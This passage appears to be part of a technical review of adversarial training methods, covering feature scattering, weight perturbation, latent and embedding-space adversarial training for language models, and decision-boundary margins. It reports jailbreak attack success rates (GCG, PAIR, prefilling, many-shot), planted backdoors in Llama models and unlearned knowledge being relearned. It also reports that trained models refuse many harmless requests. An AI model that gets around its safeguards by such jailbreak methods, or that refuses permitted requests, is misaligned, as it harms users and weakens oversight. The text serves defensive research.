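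The full attack also divides the scores by the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, starts with large steps and tries each wrong class as a target. It lowered feature scattering's robust accuracy to 36.02%, or to 35.94% with a much longer search, and adversarial interpolation's to 35.14%. These figures are only 0.7 and 1.3 points below AutoAttack's, so AutoAttack had already found most of the adversarial examples that LAFEAT could find. For RST with AWP, Yu and colleagues lowered robust accuracy from 60.04% to 59.94%, but the RobustBench entry does not include this drop.

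### The robustness that remains

A network trained with feature scattering still classifies about 36% of the test pictures correctly under the strongest of these attacks, while an ordinarily trained network gets almost none right. Feature scattering therefore makes a network more robust. Its clean accuracy is also 89.98%, nearly three points higher than the standard network's in Croce and Hein's comparison. Higher clean accuracy usually comes with lower robustness, which may explain some of the gap, but other methods have balanced the two much better. RST, on the same architecture, had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, though it needed half a million extra pictures.

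Feature scattering takes only one attack step per batch, and the low training compute is a better argument for it. But a fast form of adversarial training that also takes one step, guided by labels, had 43.21% robust accuracy in the same AutoAttack evaluation, 6.6 points more than feature scattering. The fast method's clean accuracy was lower than feature scattering's, at 83.34%.

The AutoAttack evaluation of feature scattering covered only CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and Wang reported 46.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD but 30.6% with the margin loss. That 15.6-point gap is nearly twice the one on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-100 results probably overstate the method's robustness as well. On SVHN, the two attacks gave similar accuracies, 52.0% and 50.8%. That smaller gap is less suspicious, but both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples.

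## What happens when hidden activations are perturbed directly?

Feature scattering uses a network's features to choose how to change a picture, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the features themselves. It adds a worst-case perturbation to a hidden layer's activations and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. On CIFAR-10, LAT made an adversarially trained network more robust, but well-tuned adversarial training that perturbs only the pictures does better. In language models, LAT and a related method that perturbs word embeddings have made many standard attacks much less successful. The protection is uneven, and other groups have found larger gaps in it than the original papers reported.

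### Splitting the network

Any hidden layer divides a network into two parts, f(x) = g(h(x)). The first part, h, computes the activations at that layer, and g turns them into an output. LAT solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the activations and the radius r is its largest allowed size. A training step runs the input through h, uses PGD to find a change to h(x) that raises the loss, and updates the weights using the loss at the perturbed activations. If h passes the input on unchanged, this is ordinary adversarial training. The attack needs gradients only through g, so it takes less compute when the chosen layer is late in the network.

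Changing the input from x to x′ moves the activations by h(x′) − h(x). Suppose a network withstands every hidden perturbation up to size r. If no input change within the budget moves the activations by more than r, the network also withstands all of those input changes. Training can't guarantee this, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation and nobody knows exactly how far an attack on the input can move the activations.

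### Activations that no input produces

The hidden attack can also reach activations that no input produces. Suppose the input x is a single number and the hidden layer has two units, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0). The score is h₁ − 2h₂, and a positive score is correct. At x = 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the score is 1. An attack that changes x by at most 0.5 can lower the score only to 0.5, so it fails. An attack that changes each hidden unit by at most 0.5 can reach (0.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.5. But h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, so no value of x gives these activations, and LAT would use some of the network's capacity to prevent a mistake that no input can cause.

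The same freedom can be useful if h₂ instead responds only to a backdoor trigger, a pattern someone planted in the training data to make the network fail on demand. Developers who don't know the trigger can't add it to their training inputs, and small changes to those inputs may never activate h₂. An attack on the hidden activations can activate h₂ directly, and training then makes g insensitive to h₂.

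Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, make this argument for failures that developers do not foresee. They attack hidden activations only for training and do not assume that a real attacker can change them. To keep the perturbed activations realistic, they clip them to the range that occurs in the current batch. This only partly solves the problem, because in the two-unit example, clipping would still allow (0.5, 0.5) if the batch contained both positive and negative inputs.

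### Choosing the layer and the radius

As with weight perturbation, a fixed limit is a poor choice, because rescaling can make the activations larger without changing the network's answers. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, avoid this by basing the radius on how far attacks on the input move the activations:

r ∝ average of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖∞

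where x′ is the adversarial version of x. If the activations grow tenfold, so does r. With a fixed radius, a network could in principle resist the hidden attack just by making its activations larger.

Kumari and colleagues tried perturbing several layers and reported the best one for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose with depth up to layer 11 and then fell. The exact layer mattered little, since picking layer 5, 7, 9 or 11 at random for each training step worked about as well as using layer 11 throughout.

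The choice of layer mattered more in experiments by Casper and colleagues. They perturbed the activations just before the final pooling in an image network, at layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, and at layer 4 of 32 in the chat model Llama-2-7B. They found latent adversarial training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and the perturbation radius was hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Scaling the radius to each unit's usual range made no clear difference.

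Later work on language models perturbs several layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) settled on four evenly spaced layers after trying other choices, and tuned the radius for every experiment. A reimplementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, using 16 PGD steps and an L2 radius of 6.

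### Results for image classifiers

Kumari and colleagues started with networks that had already been adversarially trained on images. Attacks on the hidden layers of these networks generally succeeded more often than attacks on the images. Some of that difference is expected, because attacks on hidden layers can use activations that no image produces.

They expect hidden robustness to help against altered pictures because of a bound on how much the network can amplify a small change. If h amplifies it by at most a factor L_h and g by at most L_g, the whole network amplifies it by at most L_g · L_h. LAT aims to make g less sensitive, which lowers the bound unless h becomes enough more sensitive to cancel the gain. The network's actual sensitivity could be far below the bound in either case.

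They fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network for two more epochs, weighting the loss on perturbed activations by 0.8 and the loss on perturbed images by 0.2. The table compares this with two controls, one that continued adversarial training on images and another that added random noise to the hidden layer. All figures are percentages.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD |
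|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.27 | 46.19 |
| Random noise in the hidden layer | 87.31 | 46.41 |
| LAT | 87.80 | 53.04 |

LAT gained 6.9 points of robust accuracy and half a point of clean accuracy. As with weight perturbation, random noise had almost no effect. LAT also raised accuracy under the same attack from 22.21% to 26.41% on CIFAR-100 and from 53.52% to 59.97% on SVHN. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it raised robust accuracy from 16.04% to 20.11% but lowered clean accuracy by two points.

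Croce and Hein later measured the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 49.12%, 3.9 points below the reported figure. The baseline has no published AutoAttack result, but its accuracy would almost certainly be no higher than the 46.19% it had under PGD, so the gain is at least about 2.9 points. If the baseline is as robust as the standard network in Croce and Hein's comparison, which had 44.04%, the gain is about five points. Most of LAT's improvement over its baseline therefore seems to be real.

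That baseline was weak, though. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training on a wide network, just by choosing a better weight decay. That is 3.1 points higher than LAT, although clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower. LAT might also improve a well-tuned network, but the 2019 experiments did not test this. Some of its gain may only make up for poor settings in the first round of training.

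### Unforeseen attacks and backdoors

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT protects against kinds of failure not seen in training. They planted backdoors in three types of model, then fine-tuned each model on clean data using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random noise in the hidden activations. For the two text models, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings. LAT's perturbations were untargeted, meaning they raised the loss on the correct answer without aiming for any particular wrong one.

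The results are trade-off curves between clean and robust performance, not attack success rates for single models. For an ImageNet classifier tested with 18 unfamiliar attacks, LAT increased the area under the curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a picture. For the text classifier, it was about 1% for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors.

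In Llama-2-7B, LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding perturbations did when fine-tuning used one dataset, but worse when it used another. With some settings, all three methods made a backdoor harder to remove. Ordinary adversarial training also made many versions of the image network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse.

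### Perturbing the embeddings of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. Tokens are discrete, so PGD can't move them in small steps, and searching for harmful prompts during training is slow. PGD can perturb the embeddings instead, because they can change continuously. This is LAT with the earliest possible split, where h is only the lookup from tokens to embeddings.

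Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, developed two such methods. Both start with a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Ten gradient steps change the request's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely. This is a targeted attack, since it aims for a specific output. The first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then minimizes

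−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The third trains the model to keep answering ordinary prompts, because a model can satisfy the first two by refusing everything.

The second method, CAPO, has no such term. It compares the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer with the same odds in the original model without an attack. If R is the first of these odds divided by the second, the loss is

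(ln R − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the target for ln R is 2, so training aims to make the odds of refusing about e² ≈ 7.4 times what they were. The loss rises again past this target, which discourages ever stronger refusal.

The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which two automated attacks succeeded, before and after training. MT-Bench scores the quality of a chat model's answers out of 10.

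| Model and method | GCG attack | PAIR attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.14 → 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.28 → 5.51 |
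| Llama-2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 6.27 → 6.04 |

Training on perturbed embeddings (CAT) protected every model against GCG, though none saw a GCG prompt during training. The same fine-tuning without the embedding attack gave almost no protection, so the perturbations are essential to the defense. Protection against PAIR was far less consistent, with no benefit for Phi-3-mini and little for Mistral, probably because a jailbreak can be an entirely different text whose embeddings lie far outside the radius of the perturbations used in training.

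Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, can substitute for GCG. For a correlation that high, the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, and the PAIR results show that embedding attacks can't substitute for every attack.

The trained models were less helpful, scoring lower on MT-Bench in all seven rows. On 40 harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, Phi-3-mini's compliance fell from 97.5% to 65% with CAT and to 90% with CAPO. Zephyr refused none of 5,700 ordinary exam questions before CAT and 217 afterwards. R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on actual attack prompts, led to 308 refusals.

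The main advantage of CAT and CAPO over R2D2 is that they need less compute. R2D2 took about 166 million forward and backward passes through the model, while CAT took 234,000 (about 700 times fewer) and CAPO took 553,000 (about 300 times fewer).

### Targeted attacks on hidden layers

Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding perturbations with targeted attacks on deeper layers. To defend against jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, changing only the activations at the prompt's tokens. The attack makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training does the reverse. A separate loss term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

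The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B in percent, averaged over three runs for the trained models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are also in percent.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| Refusal training with embedding and hidden attacks | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

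Refusal training without perturbations accounted for much of the improvement, except under PAIR. Adding the perturbations further lowered the success rate of all four attacks. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times as much compute as refusal training alone, though R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as this method. Compliance with harmless requests stayed at 99.8%.

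These results do not separate the effect of attacking the hidden layers from that of attacking the embeddings, because Llama-3 had no run with embedding attacks alone. Llama-2 did, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding hidden attacks gave it the best average robustness. They also trained Llama-3 with untargeted hidden attacks. Compared with targeted training, this worked about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG, so aiming the training attacks at the harmful answer helps.

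The absolute attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. For PAIR attacks on the original Llama-3, the success rate was 8.9% under one automatic grader and 54.0% under another. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak their best model by hand.

They had clearer success with backdoors. They took five language models that gave harmful answers when a secret trigger appeared and, without using the trigger, trained them to prefer harmless answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, the score with the trigger present was −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 when hidden attacks were added. The hidden attacks lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. But the training relied on knowing roughly what bad behaviour to look for, and developers may not know that about a real backdoor.

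The third application was unlearning, where earlier researchers had also tried weight perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr 7B, then tried to restore it by retraining the model on two examples. On average, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance after unlearning without hidden attacks and 59.9% after unlearning with them. Hidden attacks therefore made relearning somewhat harder, but most of the lost performance still came back.

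### Evaluations by other groups

The most detailed outside comparison comes from *MixAT* (2025), which also proposes a rival defence. It counts a model as safe on a request only if the model withstands every attack in a standard set, much as AutoAttack does for images. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B in percent. The last column is the share of harmless requests with alarming wording that the model answered.

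| Model | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack succeeds | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT, retrained | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, published model | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 37.5 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |

PAIR succeeds 70% less often against the published LAT model than against the original model, similar to the 63% reduction in Sheshadri and colleagues' own test. But its absolute success rate is 20.0%, compared with 3.3% in that test, and for 40% of the requests at least one attack works. The loss of helpfulness is also much larger than the original tests suggested, because the model refuses over a third of the safe requests. CAT did well against GCG and failed against PAIR, as it had on Phi-3-mini and Mistral.

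LAT was difficult to reproduce in the experiments reported in *MixAT*. On Zephyr 7B, one retrained version kept its MMLU score, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests, compared with 100% for the undefended model. Another version lowered this to 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had less reason to tune LAT than their own method, so these runs may understate what LAT can do. The results also fit Casper and colleagues' warning that LAT takes more effort to configure.

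The rival defence perturbs the embeddings of both the original harmful requests and reworded versions, so training covers regions further from the original text. With this defence, at least one attack succeeded on 15.0% of requests to Zephyr, compared with 67.5% for a retrained CAT model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO.

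*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), from a second group, used LAT as a baseline. Six jailbreak methods succeeded against it 18.2% of the time on average. Four of them succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time, but LAT had a serious weakness against the other two, which succeeded 30% and 75% of the time.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes theoretically why embedding perturbations help against real prompts. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes LAT more efficient, but only for language models that classify text, and leaves open-ended answers to future work.

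The MixAT comparison used standard attacks that were not designed to defeat LAT. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) comes closer to such a test, because its attacks target how a model internally represents refusal. Models trained with LAT were more resistant than others to attacks derived from a different model, but more vulnerable to attacks derived from the LAT model itself. The second kind requires access to the model's internals, and an attacker with that access would choose it, so the result matters most for models whose weights are public. It does not show how LAT would fare against prompts designed to defeat it.

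## What do these methods change in the decision boundary?

AWP leaves more test images far from the decision boundary, but it only slightly increases the distance for the images closest to it. With feature scattering, just over half of the test images lie within 8/255 of the boundary, a larger share than with standard adversarial training. Both conclusions are inferred from attack results, because neither original paper measured how far images lie from the boundary.

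### What the original researchers claimed and measured

Wu and colleagues plotted how the adversarial loss changes when the weights move. The appendix to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* repeats these plots for other architectures, datasets, learning rate schedules and L2 attacks, but it contains no distances to the boundary. Wu and colleagues also found that AWP made the trained weights smaller in the deeper layers and more symmetric around zero. Smaller weights can make the scores change more slowly as the input moves, but, as in the linear example, this does not show where the boundary is.

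A classifier for clean pictures only has to separate the classes on the data manifold, where realistic pictures lie, and ordinary training constrains the boundary much less elsewhere. In their NeurIPS paper, Zhang and Wang see this as one cause of adversarial examples. Feature scattering is meant to expand the manifold by training on pictures moved in many directions, not just towards the current boundary. If this works, the boundary should end up further from test pictures. Zhang and Wang's evidence was a two-dimensional drawing, plots of the loss around a picture, and attacks that later proved too weak.

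### From attack results to distances

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the input margin. Suppose a network classifies a picture x correctly but misclassifies an altered picture x′ within the budget of 8/255. The class scores change continuously along the straight line from x to x′, so the predicted class must change somewhere on that line. That point is no further from x than x′ is, so the input margin of x is at most 8/255.

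Clean accuracy minus accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly but that lie within 8/255 of a boundary. The table shows the percentage of all test pictures in each of three groups. The rows without AWP use results from Ma and colleagues, who trained their own standard network, and the rows with AWP use results from Wu and colleagues.

| Training method | Misclassified without an attack | Correct, boundary within 8/255 | Correct, no adversarial example found |
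|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 12.75 | 42.80 | 44.45 |
| Feature scattering | 10.02 | 53.33 | 36.65 |
| TRADES | 15.08 | 32.38 | 52.54 |
| TRADES with AWP | 14.64 | 29.19 | 56.17 |
| RST | 10.31 | 30.13 | 59.56 |
| RST with AWP | 11.75 | 28.20 | 60.05 |

The share with a boundary within 8/255 is a lower bound, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. The ensemble attack of Ma and colleagues raised this share by 0.40 points for feature scattering but not for the standard network, so the true difference between the two may be slightly larger than the table shows.

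The share of pictures near the boundary is 10.5 points higher with feature scattering than with standard adversarial training. Part of the difference could come from the networks' different architectures. RST, which uses the same architecture as feature scattering, has a share 23 points lower, although its extra training pictures also helped.

The base loss matters even more when judging AWP. The share of images near the boundary is 13.6 points lower for TRADES with AWP than for standard adversarial training, but TRADES alone accounts for 10.4 of those points. The other 3.2 points are the difference between TRADES with and without AWP, and some of that probably comes from better training settings. The clean and AutoAttack figures for AWP may also come from different checkpoints.

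Having fewer correctly classified pictures near the boundary is not always an improvement. A picture leaves this group if the boundary moves more than 8/255 away, but also if the boundary moves past the picture, so that the network misclassifies it. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have no pictures in this group. With RST, AWP reduced the group by 1.9 points, but the share of misclassified pictures rose by 1.4 points and the share classified correctly under attack by only 0.5. With TRADES, the reduction was a real gain because the share of misclassified pictures also fell.

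### Margins at several budgets

Testing at 8/255 shows whether a picture is near the decision boundary, but not how far it is from it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack with five budgets on WideResNet-28-10 networks. They trained every network with weight averaging and used separate validation pictures to decide when to stop training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. DyART is their method, which trains directly on the input margins.

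| Budget | Adversarial training | AWP | TRADES | DyART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.65 | 84.27 | 82.92 | 85.55 |
| 2/255 | 79.08 | 78.33 | 77.69 | 79.21 |
| 4/255 | 71.24 | 70.82 | 70.68 | 71.73 |
| 8/255 | 53.20 | 53.92 | 54.28 | 54.69 |
| 12/255 | 32.94 | 35.24 | 36.65 | 35.74 |
| 16/255 | 16.12 | 20.40 | 21.59 | 20.79 |

Each figure is the share of test pictures whose input margin exceeds the attack budget, apart from any adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. AWP trails adversarial training by 1.4 points without an attack and by 0.8 points at 2/255, but leads by 0.7 points at 8/255, 2.3 at 12/255 and 4.3 at 16/255. AWP therefore mainly increased the number of pictures whose margin is well above the usual budget.

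We can use the same figures to roughly estimate the average margin, which is the area under the curve when we plot the share of pictures with a margin above ε against ε, counting misclassified pictures as having a margin of zero. If we draw straight lines between the tested budgets and cap every margin at 16/255, the average is about 8.3/255 for adversarial training and 8.5/255 for AWP, an increase of 2%. TRADES without AWP reaches about 8.6/255. The cap leaves out part of AWP's gain over adversarial training, because more pictures have margins above 16/255 with AWP.

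AWP's gain of 0.7 points at 8/255 is about half the 1.44 points that Wu and colleagues found for plain adversarial training. Weight averaging could explain the difference, since it may already provide some of the same benefit as AWP. But the architectures also differ, and Xu and colleagues do not say which base loss they combined with AWP, though it was probably the plain adversarial training loss.

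### Why a flat loss plot can hide a nearby boundary

A plot of the loss around an image covers only a few directions, so it can miss a nearby decision boundary. In the adversarial interpolation network that Ma and colleagues tested, the margin loss was almost flat in one direction from an image and steep in the opposite direction. Plotting only the flat direction would have suggested that the boundary was far away, even though it was close in the other direction.

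Random directions are even less informative, for the same reason as with weights. For a linear classifier with 3,072 colour values as input, the straight-line distance to the boundary is about √3,072 ≈ 55 times greater in a typical random direction than in the most direct one.

Deep networks, though nonlinear, show a similar pattern. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier experiments in which random changes to ordinary pictures rarely altered a network's answer. In other experiments it cites, the boundary near such pictures was flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. A plot in two arbitrary directions would probably miss the curved ones.

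A loss plot is therefore much better at revealing a nearby boundary than at ruling one out. A misclassified point within the budget shows that the boundary is close, but even if the whole plotted region is flat, the boundary could still be close in one of the thousands of other directions.

### Separated features and input margins

Distances between features can also be a misleading guide to how far a picture is from the decision boundary. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation included a defence that trains the network to place each class's features in their own region, well separated from those of the other classes. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.28%, so nearly every picture it classified correctly had a decision boundary within the perturbation budget.

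A network can separate features well and still have tiny input margins, because the layers before those features may greatly amplify small changes to the input. Suppose a picture's features lie 5 units from the boundary in feature space. If changing every colour value by up to 0.01 moves the features by at most 1 unit, an attacker needs a change of about 0.05 to cross the boundary, which exceeds the budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. If the layers amplify changes ten times as much, the attacker needs only 0.005, slightly more than one step of 1/255 on the colour scale.

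Feature scattering also pushes the boundary away from the altered images it trains on, but the images whose features moved furthest are not necessarily in the direction where the boundary is closest.

### How far the boundary moves during training

Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance to the boundary during training. They estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current picture, takes the shortest step to the linear boundary, and repeats this until the predicted class changes. The total change is an upper bound on the input margin, because a shorter route may exist.

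With ordinary training, the average distance to the decision boundary jumped after the first epoch and then declined. It kept falling late in training, when the error was already low on both training and test pictures. Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting caused the decline, because the distance also fell while test error was still improving. They also doubt that the networks were too small, because adversarial training kept the distances larger with the same architectures. This second argument is weaker, since a network may have enough capacity for large margins but not for both large margins and the highest clean accuracy.

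Adversarial training replaced half the pictures in each batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), the average distance to the decision boundary still fell, but later and more slowly than with ordinary training. On MNIST (handwritten digits), it rose slightly, and the average L2 distance was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. The added margin carried over to L2 distance even though the training attack limited L-infinity distance.

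Mickisch and colleagues did not include CIFAR-10 in their adversarial training experiments, and they did not test AWP or feature scattering. DeepFool follows gradients, so a network with misleading gradients could appear to have larger margins than it does. They recommend checking the distances with stronger attacks or formal proofs.

Misclassified pictures lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and both kinds of training moved the boundary towards them. This is expected, because the boundary has to pass over a misclassified picture before the network can classify it correctly. The picture then starts on the correct side with a margin close to zero. Gains in clean accuracy therefore add pictures with small margins, which helps to explain why the average margin can fall as the classifier improves.

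### A formula for the speed of the boundary

An average cannot show whether the boundary moves away from some pictures and towards others. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for its speed relative to each picture. Let φ be the logit margin, θ the weights and x̂ the boundary point nearest to a correctly classified picture x. The input margin R is the distance from x to x̂. If training changes the weights continuously at a rate θ′, the speed for L-infinity distance is

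s = dR/dt = ( ∇_θ φ(x̂, θ) · θ′ ) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂, θ)‖₁

The norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the picture, so the margin is growing.

The logit margin φ is zero on the boundary, so when a change in the weights raises φ at x̂, the boundary point has to move to where φ is lower. Because x̂ is the boundary point nearest to x, the gradient of φ there points back towards x in the sense relevant to this distance. Dividing the change in φ by the size of the gradient converts it into a distance.

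Adding an adjustable offset b to the linear example gives φ = 3x₁ + x₂ + b. With b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the input margin is 1. If b rises at a rate of 0.4, the speed is 0.4/(3 + 1) = 0.1, and after one unit of time the margin is 4.4/4 = 1.1. If training instead multiplies all the weights by a growing factor, confidence rises but the boundary does not move, and the formula gives a speed of zero because the score at x̂ stays at zero.

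The rise in b moves the boundary away from pictures of this class and towards pictures of the other class by the same amount, so a single update can make one picture safer and another more vulnerable.

The formula also suggests how weight perturbation could increase input margins. Replacing θ′ with a small weight shift v gives the approximate change in the margin. A shift that lowers φ at x̂ brings the boundary closer, so a network that stays correct after such shifts must already have some margin before them. But AWP chooses its shift from the average loss on a batch of adversarial examples, not from the boundary point nearest each picture. Xu and colleagues did not calculate the speed of the boundary under AWP, so their results do not test this explanation.

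### Conflicting movements within one batch

Xu and colleagues applied the formula to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training and no robust accuracy, while the other had adversarial training and 42% robust accuracy under PGD-20. For each network, they calculated one adversarial training update from a batch of images, then measured the boundary's speed relative to the images in that batch. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary was moving towards 28.8% on the first network and 29.4% on the second.

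These figures depend on finding the nearest boundary points. The researchers searched for them with 100 iterations of FAB, one of AutoAttack's component attacks, and kept only the points that passed checks for being locally nearest. About 85% of the correctly classified pictures had such a point. The researchers also replaced batch normalization because it gives a network slightly different boundaries in training and testing. The exact percentages may not carry over to the networks in the tables above.

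Some conflict is expected because an update that lowers the average loss can still raise the loss on individual pictures. A picture that loses margin in one step may regain it in the next. Over a full training run, the share of vulnerable pictures that the boundary was approaching declined but never reached zero. Robust overfitting still occurred, so less conflict on the training pictures did not stop the gap between training and test robustness from growing.

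DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) tries to reduce the conflict by giving small margins more weight. It combines the usual loss on clean pictures with a cost for each input margin R below a threshold r₀:

h(R) = e^(−αR)/α

Increasing a small margin R lowers DyART's loss more than increasing a large one by the same amount, and images with margins above r₀ add no loss. Finding the exact boundary would require a separate calculation for every wrong class, so DyART combines the wrong classes into one smoothed score. The resulting boundary lies slightly closer to the image than the real one, so if the search finds the nearest point on it, the estimated margin is never too large.

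On the ordinarily trained network, DyART reduced the share of pictures with shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3% among those within 4/255 of the boundary. After full training, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.5 points higher than plain adversarial training's and 0.8 points higher than AWP's. One training iteration took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

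The extra weight on small margins probably explains little of this gain. With the main settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, a picture at the boundary gets only e^(3 × 16/255) ≈ 1.2 times the weight of one at the threshold. When Xu and colleagues set α to zero, which weights all margins below the threshold equally, robust accuracy was 54.78%, compared with 54.69% at α = 3. The gain may instead come from training at the boundary itself or from leaving out pictures that are already far from it.

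Training on margins does not guarantee good results either. Ding and colleagues' earlier method also aims to increase input margins, but in the same comparison it reached only 44.02% at 8/255, about nine points below plain adversarial training. Xu and colleagues point out that this method weights all images equally and does not follow the exact gradient of the margin. DyART did just as well with equal weights, so the gradient seems the more likely of the two explanations.

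### Margin beyond the budget

A larger margin is useful only if an attacker could otherwise reach the boundary. Suppose a picture of class A lies at 0 on a line, a picture of class B lies at 10, and an attacker can move either one by up to 4. A boundary at 5 protects both pictures. Moving it to 7 widens the margin of the first picture, which was already protected, and cuts the margin of the second to 3, which an attacker can cross.

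Xu and colleagues cite Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), who argue that adversarial training increases margins more than necessary in adversarial directions and that this may be one reason for the loss of clean accuracy. The DyART experiments test this fairly directly, because the method stops pushing the boundary away from a picture once the distance between them reaches r₀. The table shows two runs with α = 0 that differ only in r₀. All figures are percentages.

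| Threshold r₀ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 85.10 | 54.78 | 21.55 |
| 20/255 | 82.23 | 54.82 | 24.80 |

Raising the threshold widened the margin but left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 8/255, the usual perturbation budget. It increased robust accuracy by 3.3 points at 16/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

AWP shows a similar but milder pattern in the same experiments. Compared with plain adversarial training, its robust accuracy is 4.3 points higher at 16/255 and 0.7 points higher at 8/255, while its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. Some of the margin AWP adds may therefore be more than is needed to resist an 8/255 attack. That extra margin would be useful against an attacker who can make larger changes, and AWP's advantage would then be several times larger than in the standard test.
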